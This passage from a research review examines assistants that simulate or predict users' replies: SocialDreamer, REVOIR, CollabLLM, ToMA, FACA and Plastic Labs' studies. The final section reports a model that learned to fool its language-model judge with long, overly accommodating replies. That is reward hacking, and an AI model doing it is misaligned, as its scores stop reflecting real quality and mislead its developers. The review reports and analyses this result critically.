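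The conversation itself may also have changed Bob's mind, so each hypothesis comes with predictions about his state after each reply. The system combines these predictions using the new weights to get its starting point for the next turn.

CToM also compares its forecasts with real replies, but only in training, where it learns the habits of users in general. SocialDreamer learns about one person during one conversation and leaves the model unchanged. Its arithmetic can make its conclusions seem more exact than they are, because a language model supplies all the probabilities and judges how well the forecasts match the replies. That model may be badly calibrated, so events it gives a probability of 0.6 may not happen 60% of the time. Sun and colleagues hope that training on interaction data will improve its calibration.

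### What SocialDreamer gained

Sun and colleagues tested SocialDreamer on 90 of SOTOPIA-hard's 100 cases, leaving out five about taking revenge and five about selling something the seller didn't own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent, GPT-6.1 Terra was its partner and GPT-6.2 Sol was the judge. The agent's goal score averaged 4.49 with SocialDreamer, compared with 3.44 when it answered directly and 3.58 with Foresee and Act.

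One of the two ablations drops the Bayesian update, so the system re-estimates the other person's state from the whole conversation at every turn. The other also drops the predicted replies and predicts only the resulting situation.

| Score (range) | Direct | Foresee and Act | No update or replies | No update | SocialDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (0 to 10) | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.93 | 4.21 | 4.49 |
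| Believability (0 to 10) | 8.49 | 7.86 | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.72 |
| Knowledge gained (0 to 10) | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5.57 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Financial benefit (−5 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| Secrets (−10 to 0) | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Social rules (−10 to 0) | −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.49 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

Foresee and Act's advantage over direct answering is only 0.14 points here, or 4%. This suggests that a gain of 18% is far from typical, though a single pairing of a newer model with itself doesn't refute the earlier gains. The absolute scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the partner and the judge are different.

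SocialDreamer leads Foresee and Act by 0.91 points. The update accounts for 0.28 of this and the explicit replies for another 0.28. The remaining 0.35 is there even without predicted replies. It could come from considering several hypotheses, from weighing outcomes against the goal, or from more computation. With three hypotheses, three candidate messages and three replies to each, for example, the system would have to simulate 27 outcomes before sending one message. Sun and colleagues don't report how much computation SocialDreamer uses, and they have no baseline that uses the same amount in a simpler way, such as writing many messages and picking the best.

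The 90 cases may also cover only 18 different situations. The two excluded topics had five cases each, which suggests that the test repeats each of its 20 scenarios with five pairs of characters. If so, the result might depend heavily on a few situations.

### Closing the deal at a worse price

Half of the 90 cases involved bargaining. SocialDreamer reached a deal in 35 of these 45 cases, and Foresee and Act in 17. SocialDreamer reached more deals by making more concessions. Its average goal score in completed deals was slightly lower (3.26 against 3.35), and its financial score across all tasks was the worst of any version.

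These figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra deals contributed to SocialDreamer's lead. If failed negotiations scored zero, SocialDreamer would average about 2.5 on bargaining and Foresee and Act about 1.3. Bargaining is half the test, so that difference would add about 0.6 to the overall average, or two thirds of the 0.91-point lead. The extra deals would account for less of the lead if failed negotiations earned some credit.

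Whether this counts as better negotiating depends on what the seller would do without a deal. A seller who has to clear a flat by Friday may gladly accept $82 for the chair, while one with other interested buyers would do better to wait. The judge seems to rate a poor deal above no deal.

SocialDreamer also did better than both baselines on persuasion and cooperation, but worse on allocation tasks, in which the two sides compete for shares of something. This conflicts less than it appears to with the earlier finding that forecasts help more in competition, because Zhou and colleagues count haggling as competitive, while Sun and colleagues group it with communication and cooperation.

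Both forecasting methods also lowered the agent's believability score, from 8.49 to 7.86 for Foresee and Act and to 7.72 for SocialDreamer. Messages that an agent has reworked to get a certain reaction may sound less natural or less like the character it is playing. An assistant has no character to maintain, but its users might well notice if its messages sounded less natural.

### Asking only when the answer would matter

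An assistant can also forecast the user's answer to a question before deciding whether to ask it. CToM doesn't do this, and its score fell when Zeng and colleagues pushed it to ask more questions. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) decides whether to ask by estimating how useful the answer would be. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested it on ADAPT, a set of simulated household tasks, and on ambiguous factual questions in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

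REVOIR starts by listing several things the user might want and having a language model rate how well each fits the conversation so far. It writes some candidate questions and imagines how the user would answer each one under each hypothesis. For every imagined answer, it updates the ratings, works out what it would then do, and scores the result. If $b$ is the assistant's current set of weighted hypotheses and $b'$ is the set after an answer, the value of asking is

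$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{act}}(b')\right] - C,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over imagined answers, $V_{\text{act}}$ is the expected value of acting, and $C$ is what the question and its answer cost the user. The assistant asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V_{\text{act}}(b)$, the value of acting immediately.

Suppose a user asks a household robot for an omelet, and there is a 70% chance that the user eats dairy and a 30% chance that they avoid it. An omelet with ordinary milk is worth 1 to someone who eats dairy and 0.2 to someone who doesn't. One with oat milk is worth 0.8 and 1, respectively. Without asking, ordinary milk has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and oat milk has 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, so the robot would use oat milk. If it asks first, it can always make the right omelet, worth 1. Subtracting 0.05 for the burden of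 asking leaves 0.95, so the robot should ask. But if it were already 95% sure that the user eats dairy, ordinary milk would be worth 0.96 without asking, so it should not ask.

A more common approach is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty the most. Suppose the robot also considers it equally likely that the user will read or listen to the radio over breakfast. Asking about this would provide 1 bit of information, while asking about dairy would provide only 0.88, so a robot that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty would ask about the radio. REVOIR wouldn't ask about it, because the answer doesn't affect the omelet.

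The calculation changes when the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose the user wants a written recipe instead, and a correction also subtracts 0.05 from the value of the result. A recipe with ordinary milk is right 70% of the time and needs one correction otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.985. Asking first always subtracts 0.05, which leaves 0.95, so it is better to write the recipe and fix it if the user objects. This is a reason not to hide every doubtful draft from the user, at least where drafts are quick to read and mistakes are easy to undo.

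To save computation, REVOIR sets the probability of a correction to one minus the weight of its highest-weighted hypothesis, instead of predicting whether each user would make one. This happens to give the right figure in the omelet example, 0.3, but in general it could be far off, because a user might be happy with an answer written for someone with different needs.

### Results on household tasks

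In ADAPT, the assistant plans cooking tasks in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on Llama 3.1 70B without training the model. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples in its instructions, and 56.0% for new users. A version of the model trained specifically to ask questions on these tasks satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked questions did about six points worse than REVOIR.

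The examples account for about half of REVOIR's lead over the trained model. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% of preferences in the two groups, about the same as always asking, but with one eleventh as many questions. Knowing what other people often want therefore helped considerably even with new users, as expected if much of forecasting consists of knowing common preferences.

The assistant asked few questions even though the penalty for each was only 0.0005, on a scale where perfect satisfaction is 1. It stopped when it expected almost no benefit from another answer. The comparison with the trained model is not quite even, however. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original ADAPT experiments, in which the assistants could ask questions while they worked, whereas REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting. They consider this a disadvantage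 for REVOIR, but it also makes the tasks different. REVOIR also used the test's own scoring formula to evaluate its plans, although it had to guess the preferences that go into the formula.

### Results on ambiguous questions

The other test used questions with several reasonable interpretations. For instance, a question like "Who won the World Cup?" could be about any year's men's or women's tournament. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had one interpretation in mind, and also scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when its first answer was final.

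| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary reasoning before each message | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Reduce uncertainty, tightest word limits | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Reduce uncertainty, loosest word limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Best of 20 attempts, after a vote on whether to ask | 5.6 | 0.564 |
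| Reword the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The last row is a realistic upper limit, because the model had the correct answer and only had to put it in its own words. With about two questions, REVOIR closed a third of the gap between answering immediately and that limit. It was more efficient than the alternatives, but its lead in correctness was small. Generating 20 attempts and choosing among them did slightly better but used more computation.

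Almost six questions is a lot to ask someone who wanted a simple fact. The number is high because, in this test, REVOIR penalized a message only if it exceeded a word limit, which ranged from 100 to 400 words for the assistant and from 50 to 200 for the user. The assistant could therefore ask any number of short questions without a penalty. CToM penalizes every user message, which is closer to what people probably mind.

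When the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its correctness was 0.56 to 0.57. It was the only method with this model that needed fewer questions and corrections in this setting than when its first answer was final. The uncertainty-reducing version reached 0.58 at best, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections to do so.

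Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, which made its answers less correct. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it has understood the request. Models that reason before answering may therefore still benefit from an explicit step in which they predict the user's reply.

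Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user against people, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. People agreed with the automatic scores in 41 of 57 cases. No real users talked to the assistant, so a later trial would be needed to find out whether their answers are as helpful as the imagined ones.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early. Suppose the robot can make a special dish only if the user eats eggs and owns a certain pan, and each is unlikely enough that confirming just one wouldn't change the robot's plan. Each question seems worthless by itself, so the robot asks neither, even if asking both would be worthwhile.

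## Training on simulated later turns: CollabLLM and related methods

SocialDreamer and REVOIR simulate the other person's replies whenever they choose a message. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simulated replies during training. It had a simulated user continue conversations from candidate messages, then trained an assistant to prefer the messages that led to good conversations. The finished assistant answers without forecasting the user's replies.

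CollabLLM addresses a bias in the usual way of training assistants, in which people, or a model standing in for them, rate one response at a time. A clarifying question gets a low rating because it contains nothing the user can use yet, and the rater never reads the later turns where it helps.

### Scoring a message by what follows it

Training begins with a conversation so far and a candidate for the assistant's next message. A user simulator, GPT-4o-mini with access to the user's goal, replies to the candidate. The assistant answers, and they continue for at most two exchanges. This happens three times from the same starting point, because the simulated user may react differently each time. A formula scores each whole conversation, and the average is the candidate's reward. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the candidate, $f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward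 is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right] \approx \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} R^*(h, m, f_i \mid g).$$

MR stands for multiturn-aware reward. The score of one conversation is

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda T, 1) + J,$$

where $S$ measures the finished work against a reference, $T$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the assistant was. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents, which tend to be longer.

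CollabLLM penalizes length far more heavily than CToM does. A coding conversation of 1,400 tokens loses 0.7 points in CollabLLM, most of what a perfect program would earn, whereas CToM's effort penalty can never exceed 0.01. CollabLLM also gives each message its own reward, while CToM gives one score to the whole conversation. Rewarding each message requires simulating up to six exchanges for every candidate.

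GPT-4o produced the training data by writing several candidate messages at each turn of a conversation. The message with the highest reward was added to the conversation, followed by the simulated user's first reply to it, and this repeated until the conversation ended. Each of the three kinds of work had 500 conversations, totaling about 2,300 to 2,600 turns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then learned either by imitating the chosen messages or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better message of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. In a further stage, the small model wrote its own candidates and learned from their rewards, using either DPO again or PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

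### When a question earns more than an answer

In the earlier temperature example, only the user knows that −999 means the sensor was off. The assistant could write the program immediately or first ask whether any readings need special treatment. In this invented example, each choice has three simulated continuations.

| First message | Tests passed ($S$) | Tokens | Length penalty | Judge's rating ($J$) | Score |
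|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Program | 0 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Program | 0 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Question | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Question | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Question | 0 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When the model writes the program immediately, the simulated user notices the odd averages in only one continuation, and the repairs add length. The program's average score is 0.03 and the question's is 0.97, so training makes the question more probable. The judge's bias toward questions accounts for 0.4 of that gap, but the question would still score higher without it.

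CToM's forecast couldn't reveal the −999 rule, but CollabLLM's simulated user knows it during training, so asking the user leads to better results in the simulated continuations. The assistant only has to learn that requests like this one tend to come with unstated rules, without predicting the user's answer.

Wu and colleagues give a real case with the same pattern. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. The model without CollabLLM training immediately writes one that also converts everything to lowercase and deletes common words, which the user never requested. The simulated user objects, but the final program is still wrong. The CollabLLM model asks about the details first, and its program passes every test. A judge that saw only the first messages rated the premature program as more helpful than the question. Both scored zero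 on a measure based only on the finished work, since one program was wrong and the other didn't exist yet. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question.

### Results with simulated users

The tests covered Medium articles, BigCodeBench programs and competition mathematics, with a simulated user whose first request is vague. Zeng and colleagues later took their writing tasks and incomplete opening requests from this work. The comparison systems included the Llama model without this training, both on its own and with long instructions to be proactive and ask questions. The document score is BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. The code and mathematics scores are percentages of correct solutions. Cells with three figures give the results for documents, code and mathematics, in that order.

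| Version | Documents | Code | Mathematics | Assistant tokens (thousands) | Interactivity (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 2.49 / 1.59 / 3.40 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Proactive instructions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 2.18 / 1.51 / 2.90 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Copying the best messages | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 2.21 / 1.35 / 2.88 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 2.00 / 1.35 / 2.59 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
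| DPO on its own messages | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 2.00 / 1.31 / 2.37 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as 18.5% higher task performance, which is the average relative gain of the last row over the proactive instructions. The absolute gains are only 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The mathematics test had 200 problems, so the trained model solved 33 and the instructed model solved 25. The standard error of that 4-point difference is about 3.5 points. The conversations also became shorter in all three domains, by 13% on average.

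Interactivity rose the most, by an average of 46%. This is the least surprising result, because an assistant that asks all the relevant questions gets top marks under the judge's instructions, and the training reward includes a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is.

An ablation on the document tasks provides better evidence that looking ahead helps. Wu and colleagues trained one version on the immediate helpfulness of each message, another on its immediate contribution to the task, and a third on the full formula with no simulated continuation. All three did worse than the versions that simulated one, two or three later exchanges. The third is the most useful comparison because it used the same judge and length penalty as the versions with simulation. Longer simulations generally helped, but two exchanges gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

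### A study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a short piece of fiction or a personal statement. Each worked with one of three anonymous assistants: the untrained model, the model with proactive instructions, or CollabLLM. Participants first chose a topic from a list and made private notes about what they wanted. They then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant, rating it from 1 to 10 after every three, and finally rated the document and the overall interaction.

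According to the published summary, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The satisfaction figure is probably the percentage-point difference between the 56.9% of people who rated their document 9 or higher with CollabLLM and the 39.3% who did so with the untrained model. The share who gave at least 8 hardly differed (91.4% and 88.5%). So most people were already satisfied with the untrained model, and CollabLLM moved some ratings from "good" to "very good".

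These percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. At those sizes, the 17.6-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The engagement result is somewhat clearer, since 63.8% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of the other two assistants rose.

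Conversations lasted 28.4 minutes on average, so a 10.4% reduction is about three minutes. CollabLLM also took 15.6% less time than the model with proactive instructions, a more interesting comparison because both ask questions. Participants complained that the instructed model kept repeating its questions. Some liked CollabLLM's questions because they raised things the writer hadn't considered, though one person had to repeat information the assistant already had. Every conversation had to include at least eight exchanges, which limits what the times show, because nobody could finish early with an assistant that understood them at once.

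The set-up also favored assistants that ask questions. The researchers instructed participants to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all in, and instructed the simulated user in training to begin with vague or incomplete requests. Someone who writes everything they want in the first message would presumably gain less from CollabLLM.

The comparison also did not include a version of CollabLLM trained on immediate rewards. CollabLLM's training began with conversations written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, while the two comparison systems had no such training. Some of the preference for CollabLLM could come from its having learned GPT-4o's way of writing. The ablation that isolates the effect of simulating later turns used only simulated users.

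Suh and colleagues based a later study on this one, with 283 people comparing two assistants' answers side by side. An assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won only 50.6% of the comparisons with its untrained version. The study doesn't directly repeat CollabLLM, because it used a smaller model and a judge's rating of the whole conversation as the reward. But it shows that training with a simulated user doesn't reliably produce an assistant that people prefer.

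### Habits in place of forecasts

The human study is still some of the best evidence that assistants benefit from training that considers the user's later reactions. But it doesn't test whether forecasting the reply before each answer helps, and it can't show whether CollabLLM's good messages came from anticipating these particular people. An assistant that had learned to ask every blogger about tone and audience might have done as well.

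Another test suggests that much of what the model learns is a general habit of asking questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on code with questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. It can tell the two apart to some degree, but mostly it asks more often. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that this training makes a model more likely to write plausible user replies, which is also compatible with a general habit.

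### An earlier version with a single question

Before CollabLLM, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) judged an assistant's clarifying questions by the answers they led to. It used short factual questions for which people had recorded several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A simulator replied to the clarifying question as each user, and a model then answered the original question. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

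Suppose four people ask the same question but expect four different answers. An immediate answer can satisfy only one of them. A clarifying question that lets the model satisfy three scores higher. If the clarifying question lets the model satisfy only one, the two options tie, and the training favors answering immediately.

The table shows F1, which here combines the share of expected answers that the system gave with the share of its answers that someone expected. The third row uses the same candidate questions as the fourth but ranks them with a standard reward model that rates each message alone.

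| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions rated alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions rated by their outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Rating questions by their outcome added 4.4 to 5.6 points over rating the questions in isolation. Both versions always ask a question, so the gain is fairly direct evidence that later turns show which questions are useful.

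The gain from asking at all is harder to interpret. On questions with only one acceptable answer, asking raised the Llama 2 system's score from 25.4 to 38.3, even though there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model recall the right answer. But the simulated user knew the answer, and although the experiment discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still hint strongly at it. A real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give that hint.

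Learning when to ask was much harder than learning what to ask. A Llama 2 model trained to decide when to ask did so about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognizing questions it could already answer correctly, which is arguably more useful. The method also covers only one clarifying question, so the model can't learn to follow up on an unclear reply.

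### Guessing at motives and looking ahead

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToMA, short for ToMAgent, which combines simulated later turns with written guesses about what both sides think and want. It is trained on SOTOPIA's role-played conversations, such as one between two friends camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The model writes two hypotheses about the characters' mental states and two possible messages for each hypothesis. A simulation continues the conversation from each of the four messages for up to four turns, and a judge rates how far both characters achieved their goals. The model then trains on the hypotheses and messages with the best average rating, learning to write the hypothesis first and then a message based on it.

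ToMA averages the two characters' scores, so it fits an assistant better than Foresee and Act or SocialDreamer, which pursue one side's goal. Unlike CollabLLM's model, ToMA's still writes out a guess about motives before it speaks once it has been trained. But a guess enters the training data because a good conversation followed, whether or not the guess was true.

The table shows goal scores, from 0 to 10, on 70 difficult conversations in which both characters used the same version of the model.

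| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, writes mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on messages only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| ToMA | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Instructing a model to write down mental states helped about as much as training it on successful messages without them. ToMA did best with all three models, though on Qwen2.5-7B the messages added nothing to training on mental states alone. The lookahead's contribution can't be determined from the table, because every trained version learned from examples that the simulations had selected. Measuring it would have required a version trained on randomly chosen hypotheses and messages. Hwang and colleagues tried longer simulations on the smallest model and found no clear trend. The average over three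 kinds of score was 4.01 with four turns, 4.24 with six and 4.06 with eight.

Much of ToMA's improvement also disappears when the other character is played by a model that, like a user, has not had this training. Averaged over four such partners, the joint goal score rose by only about 0.13 for the 3B model and 0.12 for the 7B model, relative to untrained versions that also wrote mental states, compared with gains of 0.61 and 0.46 in the table. The 3B model's own goal score fell slightly. A smaller effect is expected when only one participant is trained, but the drop is large enough to suggest that ToMA learned partly to cooperate with copies of itself.

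### Learning from the reply that arrives

All these methods simulate extra turns to see what follows from a message. But an ordinary training conversation already contains the user's next reply, which is often a good clue to how well the assistant just did. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which uses this reply without predicting it. FACA was developed for customer-service assistants that talk to a simulated user and use software tools.

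Along with each message, the simulated user produces a private label for what it is doing. Confirming something, ending the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing its mind counts as −1, and vague replies count as 0. The assistant never sees the label. FACA compares it with the labels at the same point in other conversations on the same task, then adds the result to the usual GRPO score for everything the assistant did since the user's previous message:

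$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reaction}}.$$

In the earlier GRPO example, one of four conversations succeeded, which gave it a score of +1.5 and each of the others −0.5. Suppose the user's second reply is positive in the successful conversation and in one of the failures, and negative in the other two. The reaction scores are about +0.87 for the positive replies and −0.87 for the negative ones. The assistant's work before that reply now scores −0.07 in the failed conversation with the positive reply and −0.93 in the other two failures, so training discourages the bad steps much more than the reasonable ones. The model can also learn from tasks on which every conversation succeeded or every one failed, which would otherwise provide no signal. Such tasks made up 39% of the groups with an 8-billion-parameter model and 31% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

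Compared with training on outcomes alone, FACA raised the success rate across nine sets of customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% with the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% with the larger. Zhao and colleagues trained each version three times, and FACA did better every time. But most of the gain comes from two sets of telecom tasks. On one of them, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger.

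Telecom support suits the method because the user changes settings on their own phone and reports what happened, so their next message shows directly whether an instruction worked. When an assistant changes an airline booking in a database, the user may thank it without knowing it made a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the content of the reactions mattered, using one training run of the smaller model for each condition.

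| Reactions used in training | Success over all nine sets (%) | Telecom success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Correct | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Randomized | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Moved by one user turn | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Randomizing the reactions eliminated the whole gain, as did attaching each reaction to the wrong stretch of the conversation. The gain therefore can't have come just from giving different parts of a conversation different scores. A comparable control for CToM would train the model on user replies shuffled between tasks. If the shuffled replies worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than learning how users respond to particular drafts.

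FACA's labels are cleaner than those a real user would provide, because the simulator reports its own intentions. Zhao and colleagues suggest inferring the label from the visible message instead, but they haven't tested this or tried the method with real users. Some labels also mark the assistant at fault for things it didn't cause, as when a user changes their mind for unrelated reasons.

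## Modelling what users think rather than what they will say

CToM predicts the user's words. An assistant could instead infer the user's goals and beliefs and use them to guide its answer. Foresee and Act, SocialDreamer and ToMA do some of this, but mainly to predict or steer the next few turns. Suppose someone wants help explaining the snowball problem to a child. The assistant might predict the reply "That's too hard for a seven-year-old," which identifies one fault in one draft. If it instead inferred that the user can do the arithmetic and wants something simple to say aloud, it could improve every draft, including the first, though the user may never say anything that confirms the inference.

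### The case against predicting words

Plastic Labs, whose product Honcho builds profiles of an AI system's users, began by predicting those users' next messages. Its developers soon decided that exact prediction was very hard and not much use. A language model can predict what people in general might say, but predicting what one person will say at one moment takes far more information about that person than the model has. The developers point out that even lifelong partners can't reliably predict each other's sentences, though they usually know how the other is feeling. Even a correct prediction gives an assistant little to act on, because it is only one message.

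The researchers preferred to have the model describe the user's state of mind, including emotions, beliefs, preferences and knowledge. The description contains many claims, so some will probably be useful even if the rest are wrong. Its mistakes show gaps in the system's information about the user, and developers can inspect it to see how well the system models that person. The assistant can also use it for several purposes, such as choosing the tone and content of an answer.

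This argument has less force against CToM than against exact prediction. The loop needs only a forecast of whether the user will object and roughly why, so a forecast in the wrong words can still prompt the right revision. But a description that makes many claims is useful only if someone can check which of them are true, and some may be too vague to help. For example, "The user is interested but a little unsure" fits almost anyone who asks for help, so it is rarely wrong but gives little guidance on what to revise.

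### An early test on a tutor's users

In *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023) tried this approach on Bloom, Plastic Labs' free AI tutor. Before each message from the student, GPT-4 wrote down what the student was probably thinking, what they might say next, and what further information would improve the prediction. It then searched its stored facts about the student for that information and revised the prediction. When the student's message arrived, GPT-4 noted how it differed from the prediction and stored any new facts. For example, if GPT-4 expected a history student to ask for a summary but she asked for an original letter, it might record that she likes working from original sources.

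The experiment compared 59 conversations that used this procedure with 55 in which GPT-4 predicted from the conversation alone. GPT-4 also graded the predictions.

| Grade | With stored facts (329 messages) | Without (637 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Somewhat accurate | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Neutral | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Poor | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.7% |

Excluding neutral grades, 36% of predictions made with the stored facts were at least somewhat accurate, compared with 28% of those made without them. A chi-square test, which compares the counts with those expected if the facts made no difference, gave 5.97, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. But the test is valid only if the messages are independent, and they came from only 114 conversations. If grades within a conversation had a correlation of just 0.1, the statistic would fall to about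 3.5, below the threshold.

The stored facts mostly turned wrong predictions into vaguely right ones, and very accurate predictions became rarer. Conversations were also about half as long with the procedure, which Leer and colleagues attribute to its slower responses. The difference in length makes the comparison less fair, since messages early in a conversation may be easier or harder to predict than later ones. The experiment didn't measure whether students learned more.

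The study is still unusual and valuable because it uses real people's messages. It also shows how hard it is to model what users think without relying on their replies. GPT-4 could speculate freely about what the student was thinking, but both its grade and the facts it stored depended on what the student wrote.

### Replies can be checked

CToM can train on users' replies because they are recorded. To train in the same way on users' beliefs, which aren't recorded, researchers would have to ask users what they were thinking, invent users with known beliefs, or have another model infer the belief from the reply. Asking interrupts the user, invented beliefs may not resemble real ones, and an inferred belief may be wrong.

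Plastic Labs later returned to predicting messages for this reason. Its *Can AI Models Predict What You'll Say Next* describes a test built from 123 snippets of the team's chats on Discord, a messaging service. The model had to pick the real next message from four options. Each answer was objectively right or wrong, so the result could serve as a reward in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with nearly 60% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. It had also written the three false options for each snippet, which may have helped it spot them.

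Almost all the models predicted better when they had a person's earlier messages, and for most of them a short personality profile based on those messages worked at least as well as the messages themselves. Inferences about a person therefore helped the models predict what that person would say, and those inferences could be tested by comparing the predictions with the person's actual words.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, built this combination into training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to predict the next line of everyday dialogues written by people. They trained one version to give the real line a higher probability, as CToM does, and rewarded another when a language-model judge rated its guess as matching the real line's meaning and content. Both versions also had variants that wrote out private reasoning before predicting.

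| Version | Average log-probability of the real line | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained on real lines, with private reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's rewards | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's rewards, with private reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

Log-probabilities closer to zero are better. The last column shows how often two human annotators, comparing 100 pairs of lines without knowing which was real, preferred the model's. The judge's scores rose throughout training while the predictions got worse, because the model learned to write long, overly accommodating replies that the judge liked. (The judge was the untrained version of the same small model, so a stronger one might have been harder to fool.)

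The version with private reasoning learned which thoughts to write from how well they predicted the reply. If $x$ is the conversation, $z$ the thought and $y$ the real line, its objective is the left side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right] \le \log p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a user rejects a draft cover letter with "It still feels too formal." Before seeing this reply, the model had written two thoughts, one that the user wants to sound friendly and another that they are worried about length. It gave the actual reply a probability of 0.2 after the first thought and 0.05 after the second. The average of the two logarithms is −2.30, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the average probability, −2.08. Training raises this lower bound, partly by making the thought about friendliness more probable. This doesn't require knowing what the user believed, but it can reward a false thought,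 since "the user dislikes long words" might have predicted the same reply.

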